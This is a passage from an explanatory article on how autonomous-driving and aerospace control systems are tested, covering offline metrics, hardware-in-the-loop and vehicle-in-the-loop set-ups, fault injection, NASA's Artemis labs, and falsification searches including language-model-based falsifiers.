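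Changing the formula improved the correlation somewhat. It reached 0.61 with the absolute error, which gives less weight to large mistakes than the squared error, and 0.65 with a score that only checked whether the network chose left, right or straight on. Changing the images helped more. When Codevilla and colleagues added two cameras pointing 30° to the left and right, the correlation for the squared error rose from 0.39 to 0.77. The side cameras show roughly what a car sees when it is pointing the wrong way, so the offline test now included some of the situations a drifting car gets into. This improvement is the best support in these experiments for the account of error accumulation given above.

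The improved formulas were weaker predictors in harder tests. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested 82 variants of a more recent design on longer CARLA routes, and judged them by a "driving score" that combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions. The left, right or straight score had a correlation of 0.22 with the driving score. The correlation for another of Codevilla's best formulas fell from 0.64 to 0.56.

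Aich and colleagues propose a score that gives more weight to errors on images about which the network is unsure. They measure uncertainty by running the network several times on the same image, switching off a random selection of its internal connections each time, and seeing how much the answers vary. The weighted score reached 0.69 with this method, and 0.80 when they instead compared several separately trained networks. On a small physical car over longer routes, though, a plain average error tracked the driving score better. They also tuned the score's weights, so the method needs testing on other designs.

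### Current end-to-end systems

Newer end-to-end systems usually plan a path for the next few seconds instead of a single steering angle. Their traditional offline score is the average distance between the planned path and the one a human drove. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for such systems and found that this distance still poorly predicts how well they drive. Across seven systems, its rank correlation with the driving score was −0.36. A negative correlation is expected, since smaller errors should go with better driving, but with seven systems a value of that size could easily be chance. A system called UniAD had the smallest error and the second-worst driving score. The paper also cites Li and colleagues (2024), who matched the best offline scores on a standard set of recordings with a simple network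 that used only the car's own motion and no camera images.

A newer benchmark called NAVSIM does much better. It takes a planned path of four seconds, moves the car along it on a map of a recorded scene, and checks for trouble:

score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

The first two terms multiply the rest, so a crash can reduce the score to zero even if the ride was smooth. The test is still open-loop, since the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the system does. Across eight systems, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and the driving score on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in CARLA.

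That is a strong result, but it comes from only eight systems, so the uncertainty range runs from roughly 0.5 to nearly 1. The systems also differ in their sensors and training data, and a single system's driving score can vary by about five points from run to run. Aich and colleagues tested the NAVSIM score on their 82 variants and found that it tracked driving less closely than their own measure.

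Some rankings also changed. SafeDrive, which scored best of the eight for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, came third on NAVSIM and fifth in the loop. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to its caution, because the closed-loop benchmark penalises slow driving. This explanation is doubtful, since by their own account the version of the rules used for these scores measures slow driving separately. More convincingly, they point to how other traffic responds. If a car cuts in front of another in NAVSIM, the other car continues along its recorded path and may not hit it. In a closed loop, the other driver may brake or swerve, creating a new situation that the system has to handle.

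Offline scores may be more dependable within one family of designs. According to Wang and colleagues, a 2025 report by Baniodeh and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo found that offline error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as the company enlarged one type of model and its training data. The relationship did not hold across different types of model. An offline score might therefore be more useful to a team improving its own system than to a regulator comparing several companies.

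The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators because they cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover. Another survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), similarly classes even NAVSIM scores as "proxy evidence" and recommends at least one test on real recordings together with one closed-loop test in which the traffic reacts.

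### What component tests are still good for

Offline tests, which run on recorded data, are orders of magnitude faster than closed-loop simulation and give nearly the same result every time, so a team can run them on every new version. By comparison, Ul Haq and colleagues needed up to 20 or 30 minutes on a desktop computer for each simulated scenario, and a closed-loop evaluation in CARLA takes hours per system.

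Component tests also help to locate a fault. When the braking car hits an obstacle, the crash alone doesn't show whether the detector, the control software or the brakes failed, but a test of each part can. Breaking a score down by driving situation helps too. On real dashboard videos, one network that Codevilla and colleagues examined chose the right action 78% of the time. It was right on 90% of the straight stretches but only 32% of the turns, so its developers can start by looking at how it handles turns.

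Engineers can also build component tests from closed-loop runs. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records the messages that pass between the modules of a driving system during a full simulation, then uses them to reconstruct the inputs of the planning module, which chooses the car's path. The resulting tests detected the same 658 collision failures as the full simulations and cut the time needed to reproduce a failure by 44% to 78%. Closed-loop runs were still needed to find the collisions, but developers could then study them without repeating the full simulation.

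Finally, a component test can reject a bad version before anyone spends hours simulating it. In Codevilla's experiments, a network trained on only 12 minutes of driving had by far the largest squared error in an unfamiliar town, 0.048, and completed none of its trips there. The same score didn't help to choose between two much better networks, with errors of 0.0065 and 0.0066. The one with the slightly larger error completed 56% of its trips, and the other completed 36%. The error limit should also be generous, because a strict one would reject networks that drive safely in their own way, as the small physical car did in that bend.

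## How is the environment brought into the test?

Engineers usually begin closed-loop testing with computer models of both the system and its environment, then replace the models step by step with real parts, such as a real road. A real part can expose faults that its model left out, but it usually makes the test slower, more expensive or more dangerous. Each set-up is named after the form of the system under test, which can be a model, software, software running on the system's processor, a complete control unit or a whole vehicle.

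| Test | What is real | What is simulated | Fault it can first reveal | Time and danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing | Everything, including the control logic | A wrong rule, such as one that brakes too late | Often faster than real time; no danger |
| Software-in-the-loop | The program code | The control unit, the car and its surroundings | Coding errors, such as bad rounding | Often faster than real time; no danger |
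| Processor-in-the-loop | The code and its processor | The rest of the control unit, the car and its surroundings | Code that behaves differently on that processor | Slower; no danger |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The complete control unit | The car, the sensor signals and the surroundings | Delays, overload and faulty connections | Real time only; costly bench; little danger |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop, on a bench | The whole car | The road and the traffic | Brakes or steering that respond differently from their models | Real time only; very costly; some danger to staff |
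| Mixed reality, on a track | The car and the road | The traffic and pedestrians | Effects of a real road surface | Real time, plus resetting; virtual collisions do no harm |
| Closed track | The car, the road and the light | Nothing, but dummies replace people and vehicles | Sensors that misread real objects | Slow; danger to the car and staff |
| Open road | Everything | Nothing | Situations that nobody listed | Slowest; danger to the public |

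### From a model to a processor

Model-in-the-loop testing comes first because it needs neither finished code nor hardware. The braking car and its control rule are both sets of equations in one program, often the modelling tool Simulink. Suppose the rule is to brake when an obstacle is within the stopping distance plus a margin of 2 m, which at 20 m/s on a dry road means braking at 27 m. If the modelled road is wet and limits braking to 5 m/s², the car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle. The rule is wrong because it assumes a dry road, and engineers can correct it before writing the final code.

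In software-in-the-loop testing, the final code replaces the modelled rule, and the arithmetic often changes. *An Empirical Evaluation of White-box and Black-box Test Case Prioritization Techniques* (2025) explains that the model uses floating-point numbers, which keep many digits, while the code uses fixed-point numbers like those on the target processor. Suppose the code stores speed in whole metres per second and drops the fraction. It then treats a car doing 20.9 m/s as doing 20 and brakes 27 m from the obstacle. The car needs 20.9²/16 ≈ 27.3 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 2 m/s. The overflow that destroyed the first Ariane 5 was also an arithmetic fault in the code.

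Some faults appear only on the processor that will go into the car. Suppose a program squares the speed in centimetres per second. At 20 m/s, the result is 2,000² = 4,000,000. That number normally fits in a standard integer on a desktop computer, but on some small processors a standard integer can't exceed 32,767, so the same code overflows. Processor-in-the-loop testing can catch this because engineers compile the code for the real chip and connect the chip to a simulated car.

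None of these three tests shows how quickly the finished control unit will react. Abboush, Knieke and Rausch (2024), in *A Virtual Testing Framework for Real-Time Validation of Automotive Software Systems*, point out that the first two ignore real-time limits. The third uses a real processor, but the car is simulated on an ordinary computer that isn't required to run in real time.

### Hardware in the loop

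Hardware-in-the-loop testing uses the complete control unit, with its operating system, drivers and network connections. A second computer, called a real-time simulator, replaces the rest of the car and its surroundings. The two repeat a short cycle:

1. The plant model takes the car's last position and speed and the latest brake command, and computes the car's state one step later.
2. The simulator turns that state into the signals that real sensors would send, such as wheel speed and the distance to the obstacle, and feeds them into the control unit.
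3. The control unit processes the signals as it would in a car and sends a command to the brakes.
4. The simulator reads the command and uses it to compute the next step.

The simulator must finish each step's work before the step ends. *Real-Time Simulation in Real-Time Systems* (Zheng, 2019) lists that work as reading the inputs, solving the equations, exchanging data with any other simulators, and waiting for the next step. On Abboush and colleagues' bench, a step lasted 1 ms, the time a car at 20 m/s takes to move 2 cm, and the longest computation took 0.738 ms.

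An overrun occurs when a simulation step takes longer to compute than the time it represents. The control unit keeps running on its own clock, so the simulated car falls behind. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and every 1 ms step takes 1.25 ms to compute. While the control unit spends 0.2 s on a decision, the simulated car advances by only 0.16 s, or 3.2 m instead of 4 m. The control unit then appears to react faster than it does, and an unsafe car may pass the test.

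Simulators differ in how they handle overruns. On dSPACE's commercial systems, an overrun can stop the test with an error message. NASA's simulation software Trick lets users choose how many consecutive overruns to accept, according to its documentation, *Real-Time Synchronization Design*. The default is 100 million, which is more than a day of 1 ms steps, so a team that wants overruns to end a run has to set a lower limit.

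The 0.2 s matters a great deal to the braking car. Suppose the real control unit takes that long between receiving the sensor signals and sending the brake command. The car keeps moving at 20 m/s in the meantime, so the total distance is

20 × 0.2 + 20² / (2 × 8) = 4 + 25 = 29 m

The rule starts braking at 27 m. In a test of the control logic without timing, the car stops with 2 m to spare. With the real control unit, only 23 m remain when the brakes take hold, and the car hits the obstacle at

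√(20² − 2 × 8 × 23) ≈ 5.7 m/s

or about 20 km/h. The logic, the code and the arithmetic are the same in both tests.

Many engineers add a delay to the earlier models, but they need to know how long it should be, and it may vary. For example, a control unit might respond in 0.05 s on an empty road and in 0.2 s when it has thirty objects to track. The hardware-in-the-loop test measures this delay. A supplier could also use the test to check that the system brakes within the time a contract requires.

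Abboush and colleagues recommend such a bench partly for its low cost, whereas Matta and Carbone (2026), in *Simulink-Flight Software Bridge for Model Based Testing*, call traditional benches costly, slow and hard to scale. Abboush and colleagues are comparing the bench with prototype cars, while Matta and Carbone are comparing it with software, which can do much of the testing they need for the power system of Gateway, a space station designed for lunar orbit. Zheng cites a 2012 study of an electric motor's controller in which a software-in-the-loop set-up cost about one sixtieth as much as a hardware one. That ratio comes from a single small system and may not apply to a car. Testers also cannot speed up a bench, because the control unit runs in real time. A thousand one-minute tests take nearly 17 hours, or longer if the bench needs resetting between them.

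### Fault injection

Engineers can use the same bench to find out how the car copes when something breaks. In fault injection, they deliberately corrupt a signal or a computation during a run and watch what the system does. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles' electronics, recommends the technique. Abboush and colleagues define each fault by its type, its location, and when and for how long it occurs. Their types include a signal that freezes, arrives late, drifts or disappears. Two common ones change the true signal f(t) into

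f′(t) = g × f(t) + s

where g is a gain and s an offset. A healthy sensor has g = 1 and s = 0.

Suppose a speed sensor in the braking car develops a gain of 0.8. At 20 m/s it reports 16 m/s, so the rule computes a stopping distance of 16²/16 = 16 m, adds its 2 m margin and brakes at 18 m. Even with no delay, the car hits the obstacle at √(20² − 16 × 18) ≈ 10.6 m/s, or 38 km/h. Engineers might then add a second sensor, have the software compare the two, and inject the fault again to check that the comparison works. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) also uses a speed-sensor gain fault as its example, and records the effects on engine speed, torque and temperature as well as on the car's motion.

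The way a fault is injected can spoil the test. A common method is to add a block to the simulation that imitates the broken part, but the extra computation may cause overruns. Abboush and colleagues instead alter the messages on the cable between the simulator and the control unit, which leaves both programs unchanged. The simulation should also include the rest of the car, according to *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models* (2026), because a false engine signal can spread to the vehicle's motion and the simulated driver's reactions before it becomes visible in the recordings.

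Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, injected faults into a driving system that ran on a real embedded computer and received camera images from the CARLA simulator. They delayed or dropped images, shifted the assumed positions of the cameras, and flipped individual bits in the processors. The share of successful runs with dropped images was:

| Manoeuvre | 1% of images dropped | 2% | 5% | 10% |
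|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp turn | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

Losing one image in ten hardly affected the car when it followed another vehicle, but caused nearly half of its overtaking attempts to fail. The experiment covers only three manoeuvres, so other situations may be even more sensitive to lost images.

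The number of possible faults is a serious problem. Abboush and colleagues list nine types, which can occur together in 36 pairs. One of their test cases takes about 40 seconds, so testing every pair takes about 24 minutes for a single driving situation, choice of signals and moment of injection. Preparing the tests also takes time. Yuan and Kurdahi trained a language model to write them and estimate that it cuts preparation time by a factor of 72. Its tests reproduced the trend but were sometimes milder. For example, with 10% of images dropped, 62% of overtaking attempts succeeded instead of 55%.

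### Real vehicles with virtual traffic

A hardware-in-the-loop bench usually has no brakes or tyres, although some engineers add a real brake cylinder. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing uses the whole car. If the brakes take another 0.1 s to build up pressure, the car stops after 31 m instead of 29 m. A hardware-in-the-loop test would not reveal this delay unless the brake model already included it.

*From Code to Road* (2026) describes two ways to bring the environment into the test. Engineers can put the car on a laboratory bench, often connecting its wheels or drivetrain to a dynamometer, a machine that measures and resists their force. They can also drive the car on a physical road while software adds virtual surroundings. The bench needs less space and gives more repeatable results, but the tyres don't grip a real road. *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using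 Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024) ranks vehicle-in-the-loop testing as the most expensive and time-consuming of the three kinds of simulation compared, even with a custom-built dynamometer. Zhang, Badakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins*, save space and money by using small model cars, but a small car doesn't brake or steer exactly like a large one.

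A bench can also let people take part in tests safely. In *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists* (2025), researchers put a real car on a bench and coupled it to a bicycle simulator. A person rides the simulator, so the cyclist and the car can react to each other with no risk of a collision. A foam dummy on a track can't react to an approaching car as a person would. Engineers can use the same approach for drivers and pilots.

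In mixed-reality testing, a real car drives on a real track among vehicles that exist only in software. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes such a test at Mcity, a test track at the University of Michigan. The simulated traffic responded to the real car's position. Over several laps the car had a variety of crashes, all with virtual vehicles, so nothing needed repair. But the researchers bypassed the car's perception software and gave its driving software the exact positions of the vehicles around it. The crashes are therefore evidence about how the car plans and moves, but not about how it perceives its surroundings.

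To test that, engineers need physical objects in front of the sensors. On a closed track these are usually soft dummies. Steimle, Menzel and Maurer (2019), in *A Method for Classifying Test Bench Configurations in a Scenario-Based Test Approach*, note that a sensor may register an inflatable "balloon" car differently from a real one. A test in which a car brakes for the balloon therefore doesn't establish that it will brake for a real vehicle.

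In open-road tests, the whole environment is real, including the behaviour of other drivers. But engineers can't repeat a situation exactly, and they can't responsibly inject faults in public traffic. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) add in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that road tests expose other road users to the failures the tests are meant to find.

### How NASA divides the work

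In April 2026 NASA's Space Launch System (SLS) launched four astronauts on Artemis II, a flight around the Moon. The rocket's flight software has about 50,000 lines of code and controls the first eight minutes of flight. NASA tested it in two main laboratories at its Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama.

The Software Development Facility runs the flight software against a simulated rocket and handles most of the cases. In one two-week period in 2023, engineers completed 179 test procedures there with about 58,000 test cases, including abnormal ones. Running that many full eight-minute ascents in real time on a single rig would take more than ten months. NASA planned to move later that year to the System Integration Laboratory, where the software runs with the full set of the rocket's electronics. NASA expected the software to "fly" the mission more than 100,000 times across its laboratories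 before launch.

Both laboratories use the same simulator. *Real-Time Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation and Test Conductor Platforms* (Lee and Tobbe, 2019) describes how it represents each electronic box as a separate program. Engineers can replace any program with the real box, or the real box with its program, without recompiling the rest. The laboratory could therefore start integrated tests before all the boxes existed. *Alternating Between Software Models and Real Hardware in the System Integration Lab* (Pickard and Itzkovitz, 2020) recommends this because interface problems cost least to fix early.

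The models remain useful after the real boxes arrive, so a test with more real hardware is not better for every purpose. Tobbe, Matras and colleagues, who designed the simulator for an earlier rocket, write in *Real-Time Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation of Ares I Launch Vehicle* that they wanted a digital version of every box because some faults are hard to cause in a real one. Their simulator injects a fault either by overwriting a value that the models share or by switching on a fault built into a model.

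Laboratory tests of a rocket always use models of the engines, the sloshing fuel and the bending of the hull, and these models have to run in real time. For the bending, Tobbe and colleagues reduced a structural model with 500,000 degrees of freedom (independent ways it can move) to one with just over 500. They checked that the two models vibrated at similar frequencies and in similar shapes. Even the smaller model ran fast enough only when they split the work across several processors.

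The Orion capsule that carried the crew has its own full-scale laboratory near Denver, with real electronics and wiring. According to Lockheed Martin's *Inside the Orion Integrated Test Lab* (2025), a purely digital copy can't test how electrical signals behave in physical wires. Staff deliberately trigger faults to check the backups. In 2025 the laboratory also took part in end-to-end tests of the Artemis II mission, which Starliner did not have before its first flight.

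Gill, Gurecki and colleagues report in *The Test Like You Fly and Test What You Fly Approach* that many problems on Artemis I, the uncrewed flight of 2022, still appeared only when workers assembled the real rocket, capsule and ground equipment in Florida. The high-fidelity laboratories were in different states, and long connections between them add delays and weaken signals. Gill and colleagues don't count the problems, so it is unclear what share the laboratories had caught. They are more worried about later missions, in which some spacecraft will first meet in space, with no assembly on the ground to reveal such problems. Engineers at Davidson Technologies, a contractor, have been preparing the System Integration Laboratory's formal tests for Artemis III.

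### What the labels leave open

The names in the table at the start are only a rough guide. Lambertenghi and colleagues, who reviewed 235 studies on how simulated and real driving tests differ, warn that the names don't establish which parts of a test are real. For example, *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* uses "model-in-the-loop" for a test of the perception software in which the car follows a fixed path, so the test is open-loop despite its name.

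The hardware in a hardware-in-the-loop test may also be a substitute. Abboush and colleagues used a general-purpose prototyping computer in place of the car's own control unit. It can run the control software in real time, but if it is faster than the final unit, it will hide some of the final unit's delay. Steimle and colleagues therefore classify each part of a set-up as real, emulated or simulated. In this scheme, a prototyping computer, a balloon car and a robot that turns the steering wheel are all emulated.

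Lambertenghi and colleagues propose six components to list for every test. For the braking car, two typical set-ups might look like this:

| Component | Hardware-in-the-loop bench | Mixed reality on a track |
|---|---|---|
| Road and weather | Simulated | Real |
| Other vehicles and people | Simulated | Simulated |
| Sensing | Simulated camera images | Exact positions, with the camera bypassed |
| The car's own position | Simulated | Real |
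| Brakes, steering and motion | Simulated | Real |
| Control unit and driving software | Real | Real, but without the obstacle detector |

The track test has more real parts, but it leaves out the detector, which the bench includes. Neither test uses the real camera, so a car could pass both and still fail to brake when low sun shines straight into the lens.

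## How does a search find the situations in which the system fails?

Even with a realistic test set-up, engineers learn how the system handles low sun only if they run a test with low sun. There are too many possible situations to test them all, so engineers use a computer program to choose which ones to simulate. After each simulated run, the program measures how close the system came to breaking a requirement and uses the result to choose the next situation. Engineers call this kind of search falsification.

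### From a described situation to one test

Testers usually narrow a situation down in three steps, which Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) describe in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*. A functional scenario is a description in words. A logical scenario gives a range for each parameter, often with a probability distribution. A concrete scenario fixes every parameter, so a simulator can run it. For the braking car, they might be:

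| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional | The car approaches a stopped vehicle on a wet road |
| Logical | Speed 10 to 20 m/s, available braking 4 to 7 m/s², control delay 0.05 to 0.2 s |
| Concrete | Speed 18 m/s, available braking 5 m/s², control delay 0.1 s |

A logical scenario with ten parameters, each tested at ten values, contains 10 billion concrete scenarios. Running them all at one minute each would take about 19,000 years. Each of Ul Haq and colleagues' driving scenarios had 32 values, not ten. Varying one parameter at a time would require far fewer tests, but it can miss failures because parameters interact. In an example from Hodge and colleagues, an obstacle is dangerous only if other obstacles stand in particular places.

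ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise even when nothing in the vehicle is broken, divides scenarios into four groups by whether engineers know about them and whether they are safe. Validation concentrates on the unknown, unsafe scenarios. When a search finds one, that scenario becomes known, and engineers can work on it.

### Scoring a run

A search needs more than a pass or a fail, because it has to tell a near miss from a comfortable stop. Signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements about quantities that change over time, provides a number instead. This robustness value is positive if the run satisfied the requirement and negative if it violated it. Koll, Rosulek and Abbas (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic*, treat a value of exactly zero as inconclusive. The usual rules are:

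| Requirement | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| x is greater than c | x − c |
| not A | the value of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
| always A | the smallest value of A during the period |
| eventually A | the largest value of A during the period |

Take the requirement "the gap to the vehicle ahead is always greater than zero". The car approaches at 20 m/s from 60 m away on a dry road, and its rule orders full braking at 27 m. In one run the control unit takes 0.05 s to respond, and in the other it takes 0.2 s. The gaps are:

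| Time | Gap with a 0.05 s delay | Gap with a 0.2 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60.0 m | 60.0 m |
| 2 s | 20.4 m | 20.1 m |
| 3 s | 6.8 m | 5.3 m |
| 4 s | 1.2 m | −1.5 m |
| 5 s | 1.0 m | −2.0 m |
| **Robustness value** | **+1.0 m** | **−2.0 m** |

The gap can be negative only if the simulator lets the car pass through the obstacle. If the simulation stopped at contact, the smallest gap would be zero in every collision, so a gentle bump would score the same as a crash at full speed.

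A parked car would score +60 on this requirement. Testers can rule that out by adding "and eventually the gap is less than 5 m". The safe run scores 5 − 1 = 4 on the new part, so its total, the smaller of 1 and 4, remains +1. The parked car scores 5 − 60 = −55 on the new part, so its total is −55.

### Looking for a negative score

Falsification means minimising the robustness value over all the inputs a tester allows. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) set out the standard procedure in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification*:

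1. The program picks an input, such as one concrete scenario.
2. A simulator runs it, and a monitor computes the robustness value.
3. If the value is negative, the program has found a counterexample and stops. Whether a real car would fail in the same way is a separate question.
4. Otherwise, the program uses the inputs and values so far to pick an input that is likely to score lower, and returns to step 2 until it runs out of simulations.

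Suppose that the program may vary the braking car's speed between 0 and 20 m/s and its control delay between 0.05 and 0.2 s. The car's rule leaves a margin of 2 m, but the car uses up some of it before the brakes take hold, so the robustness value is

2 − speed × delay

The program doesn't have this formula. It only receives a value after each run:

| Try | Speed | Delay | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
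| 1 | 10 m/s | 0.10 s | +1.0 m |
| 2 | 15 m/s | 0.10 s | +0.5 m |
| 3 | 15 m/s | 0.15 s | −0.25 m |

Raising the speed lowered the value, so the program kept the higher speed and tried a longer delay, which led to a crash. If the program had received only a pass or fail, the first two tries would have looked the same. This problem is easy, though, since about one random guess in five would also find a crash. A mature system usually fails in a much smaller part of the space.

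The robustness value is generally neither smooth nor convex, so a search cannot rely on following its slope down to the lowest point. The minimum and maximum in the STL rules create kinks. For example, if a stopped vehicle and a cyclist are both ahead of the car, the score is the smaller of the two gaps, and its slope changes suddenly when the cyclist becomes the closer one.

The score can also have several valleys. Suppose the tester can place a patch of ice anywhere along the road. Ice in a bend might make the car slide a little, and ice just before the stopped vehicle might cause a crash, while ice between them does almost no harm. A program that moves the patch in small steps and accepts only improvements could get stuck in the bend and miss the crash.

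Programs therefore use methods that need only the score and can leave a valley. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse input, especially early in the search. CMA-ES draws a batch of random inputs from a region, keeps the best, and moves and reshapes the region around them.

Mixing units can mislead any of these methods. Zhang and colleagues use the requirement that whenever the engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm), the car's speed must be above 20 km/h. In other words, either the engine speed is at most 4,000 rpm or the car is doing more than 20 km/h. At each moment the value is

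the larger of (4,000 − rpm) and (speed − 20)

At 3,000 rpm and 50 km/h, this is the larger of 1,000 and 30. If the car slows to 21 km/h, it is much closer to breaking the requirement, but the value is still 1,000. The program gets no information about speed until the engine is within a few dozen rpm of the limit. If an engineer writes the same requirement in revolutions per hour, the first term becomes 60,000 and the problem gets worse.

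Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by working on one part of the requirement at a time. They chose the part with a "multi-armed bandit" algorithm, named after the problem of a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). The algorithm favours the part on which the search has made the most progress, relative to that part's own earlier values, but sometimes tries the other. In their experiments, changing the units then made almost no difference.

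### The ARCH-COMP competition

Researchers compare falsification programs in ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results. Each program gets ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations for each requirement. The test systems include a pacemaker, a line of five cars, and software that keeps an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground.

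One of the best-known benchmarks is a car with an automatic transmission. The program controls the throttle, from 0 to 100, and the brake, from 0 to 325, while the car's software chooses the gear. The first requirement is that the speed stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes each input with ten numbers, seven for the throttle and three for the brake, spread over 50 seconds. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the car reaches 119.6 within the 20 seconds, so the robustness value is about +0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, for a value of about −0.2.

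Only an input very close to full throttle breaks this requirement, and random search did not find one in 15,000 simulations. The table shows some of the 2026 results for inputs that change in steps. Each entry gives how many of ten runs found a violation and, in brackets, the average number of simulations those runs needed.

| Requirement | Random search | CRLFal (reinforcement learning) | ForeSee (tree search) | GLLMPro (language model) | Ψ-TaLiRo (Bayesian optimisation) |
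|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,132) |
| After shifting into third gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 s | 10 (1.5) | 10 (13) | 10 (1.3) | 10 (1.7) | 10 (4.1) |
| The same for fourth gear | 10 (48) | 10 (23) | 10 (40) | 10 (161) | 10 (37) |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, speed stays below 50 for the first 8 s | 10 (472) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) | 6 (782) |

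Random search did about as well as the best programs on third gear, and better than two of them on the last requirement. Khandait and colleagues declared no winner, and the programs did not compete on equal terms. CRLFal was limited to 100 simulations per run, while Ψ-TaLiRo split its 1,500 among the transmission's ten requirements. ATheNA's team studied each model and wrote hints for the search. The hint for the speed limit was to keep the throttle high and the brake low, but ATheNA failed in all ten runs.

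A search method may also get good results because the benchmarks are easy. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (2018) observes that simple, coarse inputs solve typical falsification problems either immediately or after small changes. Holding the throttle down is one such input. A failure that requires a particular sequence of events is a harder test of a search method.

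The organisers check the counterexamples by rerunning the submitted inputs. In one benchmark, the throttle angle had to stay below 61.2 degrees, and the checker rejected valid inputs that the results file had rounded up to 61.2.

### Language models as search programs

GLLMPro uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to generate inputs. In all ten runs, its first simulation broke the speed limit. The prompt contains the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the scores so far, and the model returns up to eight new inputs. GLLMPro discards invalid or repeated inputs before simulation.

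Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues (September 2026) built a similar program, LLM-Falsifier, which requests one input at a time. Its prompt also shows how the car's speed changed in recent runs and the moment that determined each score. In the main experiment, they used GPT-5-mini and allowed 100 simulations per run. They compared LLM-Falsifier with the best program on each of 21 requirements in the previous year's competition, where the limit was 1,500 (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, 2025).

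LLM-Falsifier ranked first or tied for first on 14 of the 21 requirements, based on the number of successful runs and then the number of simulations. On six of them, its first input broke the requirement in every run. A numerical method could do this only by luck, because it has no information before its first simulation, whereas a language model can use the meaning of a word like "throttle". When the researchers gave the speed-limit problem to an open model whose reasoning they could read, it wrote: "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed."

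To measure how much such knowledge helps, the researchers ran a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, with and without it. When the prompt had only numbered inputs and scores, the model found inputs that broke the speed limit in nine of ten runs and needed 25 simulations on average. With the names of the signals and the requirement added, it succeeded every time, after 1.4 simulations on average. But on one requirement for the line of cars, the extra information cut the successful runs from ten to five. And in a benchmark with a levitating magnet, the model succeeded on its first try even without names, so knowledge of physics can't explain that result.

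LLM-Falsifier found no violation of four requirements, two of which concerned staying in first or fourth gear. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute this to the gear being a whole number. The score stays at the same value, such as 0.5, while the inputs change, so it doesn't indicate how to adjust them. The input format and the limit of 100 simulations probably also mattered. Khandait and colleagues report that GLLMPro found violations of both gear requirements in all ten runs, using inputs that change in steps and up to 1,500 simulations. Even random search found violations of both every time with stepped inputs, but in the part of the competition where teams choose their own input format, it succeeded in only one run for first gear and three for fourth.

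A simpler explanation for some of the early successes is that the language model's training data may have contained the answers. The transmission benchmark has been public for more than a decade, and the competition reports print ATheNA's hints. Neither team reports checking whether the training data included this material. A fair test would use new systems whose failures nobody has published.

Language models are also slow. GPT-5-mini took about 82 seconds per step on the transmission benchmark. That delay isn't worthwhile if a simulation takes one second, but it is if a simulation takes 20 or 30 minutes, as some of Ul Haq and colleagues' driving scenarios did.

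### The most likely way to fail

In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) look for the most likely path to a failure, because the input with the lowest score is not always the most useful to engineers. They point out that an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment, and no software can prevent that crash.

Lee and colleagues developed the method on ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X is the successor to TCAS, which large airliners already carry. As part of the team that validated ACAS X, they tested prototypes in simulation and reported the results to its developers.

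Adaptive stress testing treats the environment as an opponent that learns by trial and error. At each step it chooses a disturbance, such as a turn by one of the pilots, and a statistical model gives the probability of that disturbance. The aim is to make the product of all these probabilities as large as possible, on condition that the run ends in a failure. The rewards are:

- at each step, the logarithm of the disturbance's probability
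- at the end of a run with a failure, a fixed bonus
- at the end of a run without one, a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft

Like the robustness value, the closest distance shows how near a run came to failing. The reward adds logarithms because this is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose one path to a collision needs a single manoeuvre with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and another needs three manoeuvres with a probability of 1 in 20 each, or 1 in 8,000 together. The natural logarithms add up to −6.9 for the first path and −9.0 for the second, so the first gets a higher reward.

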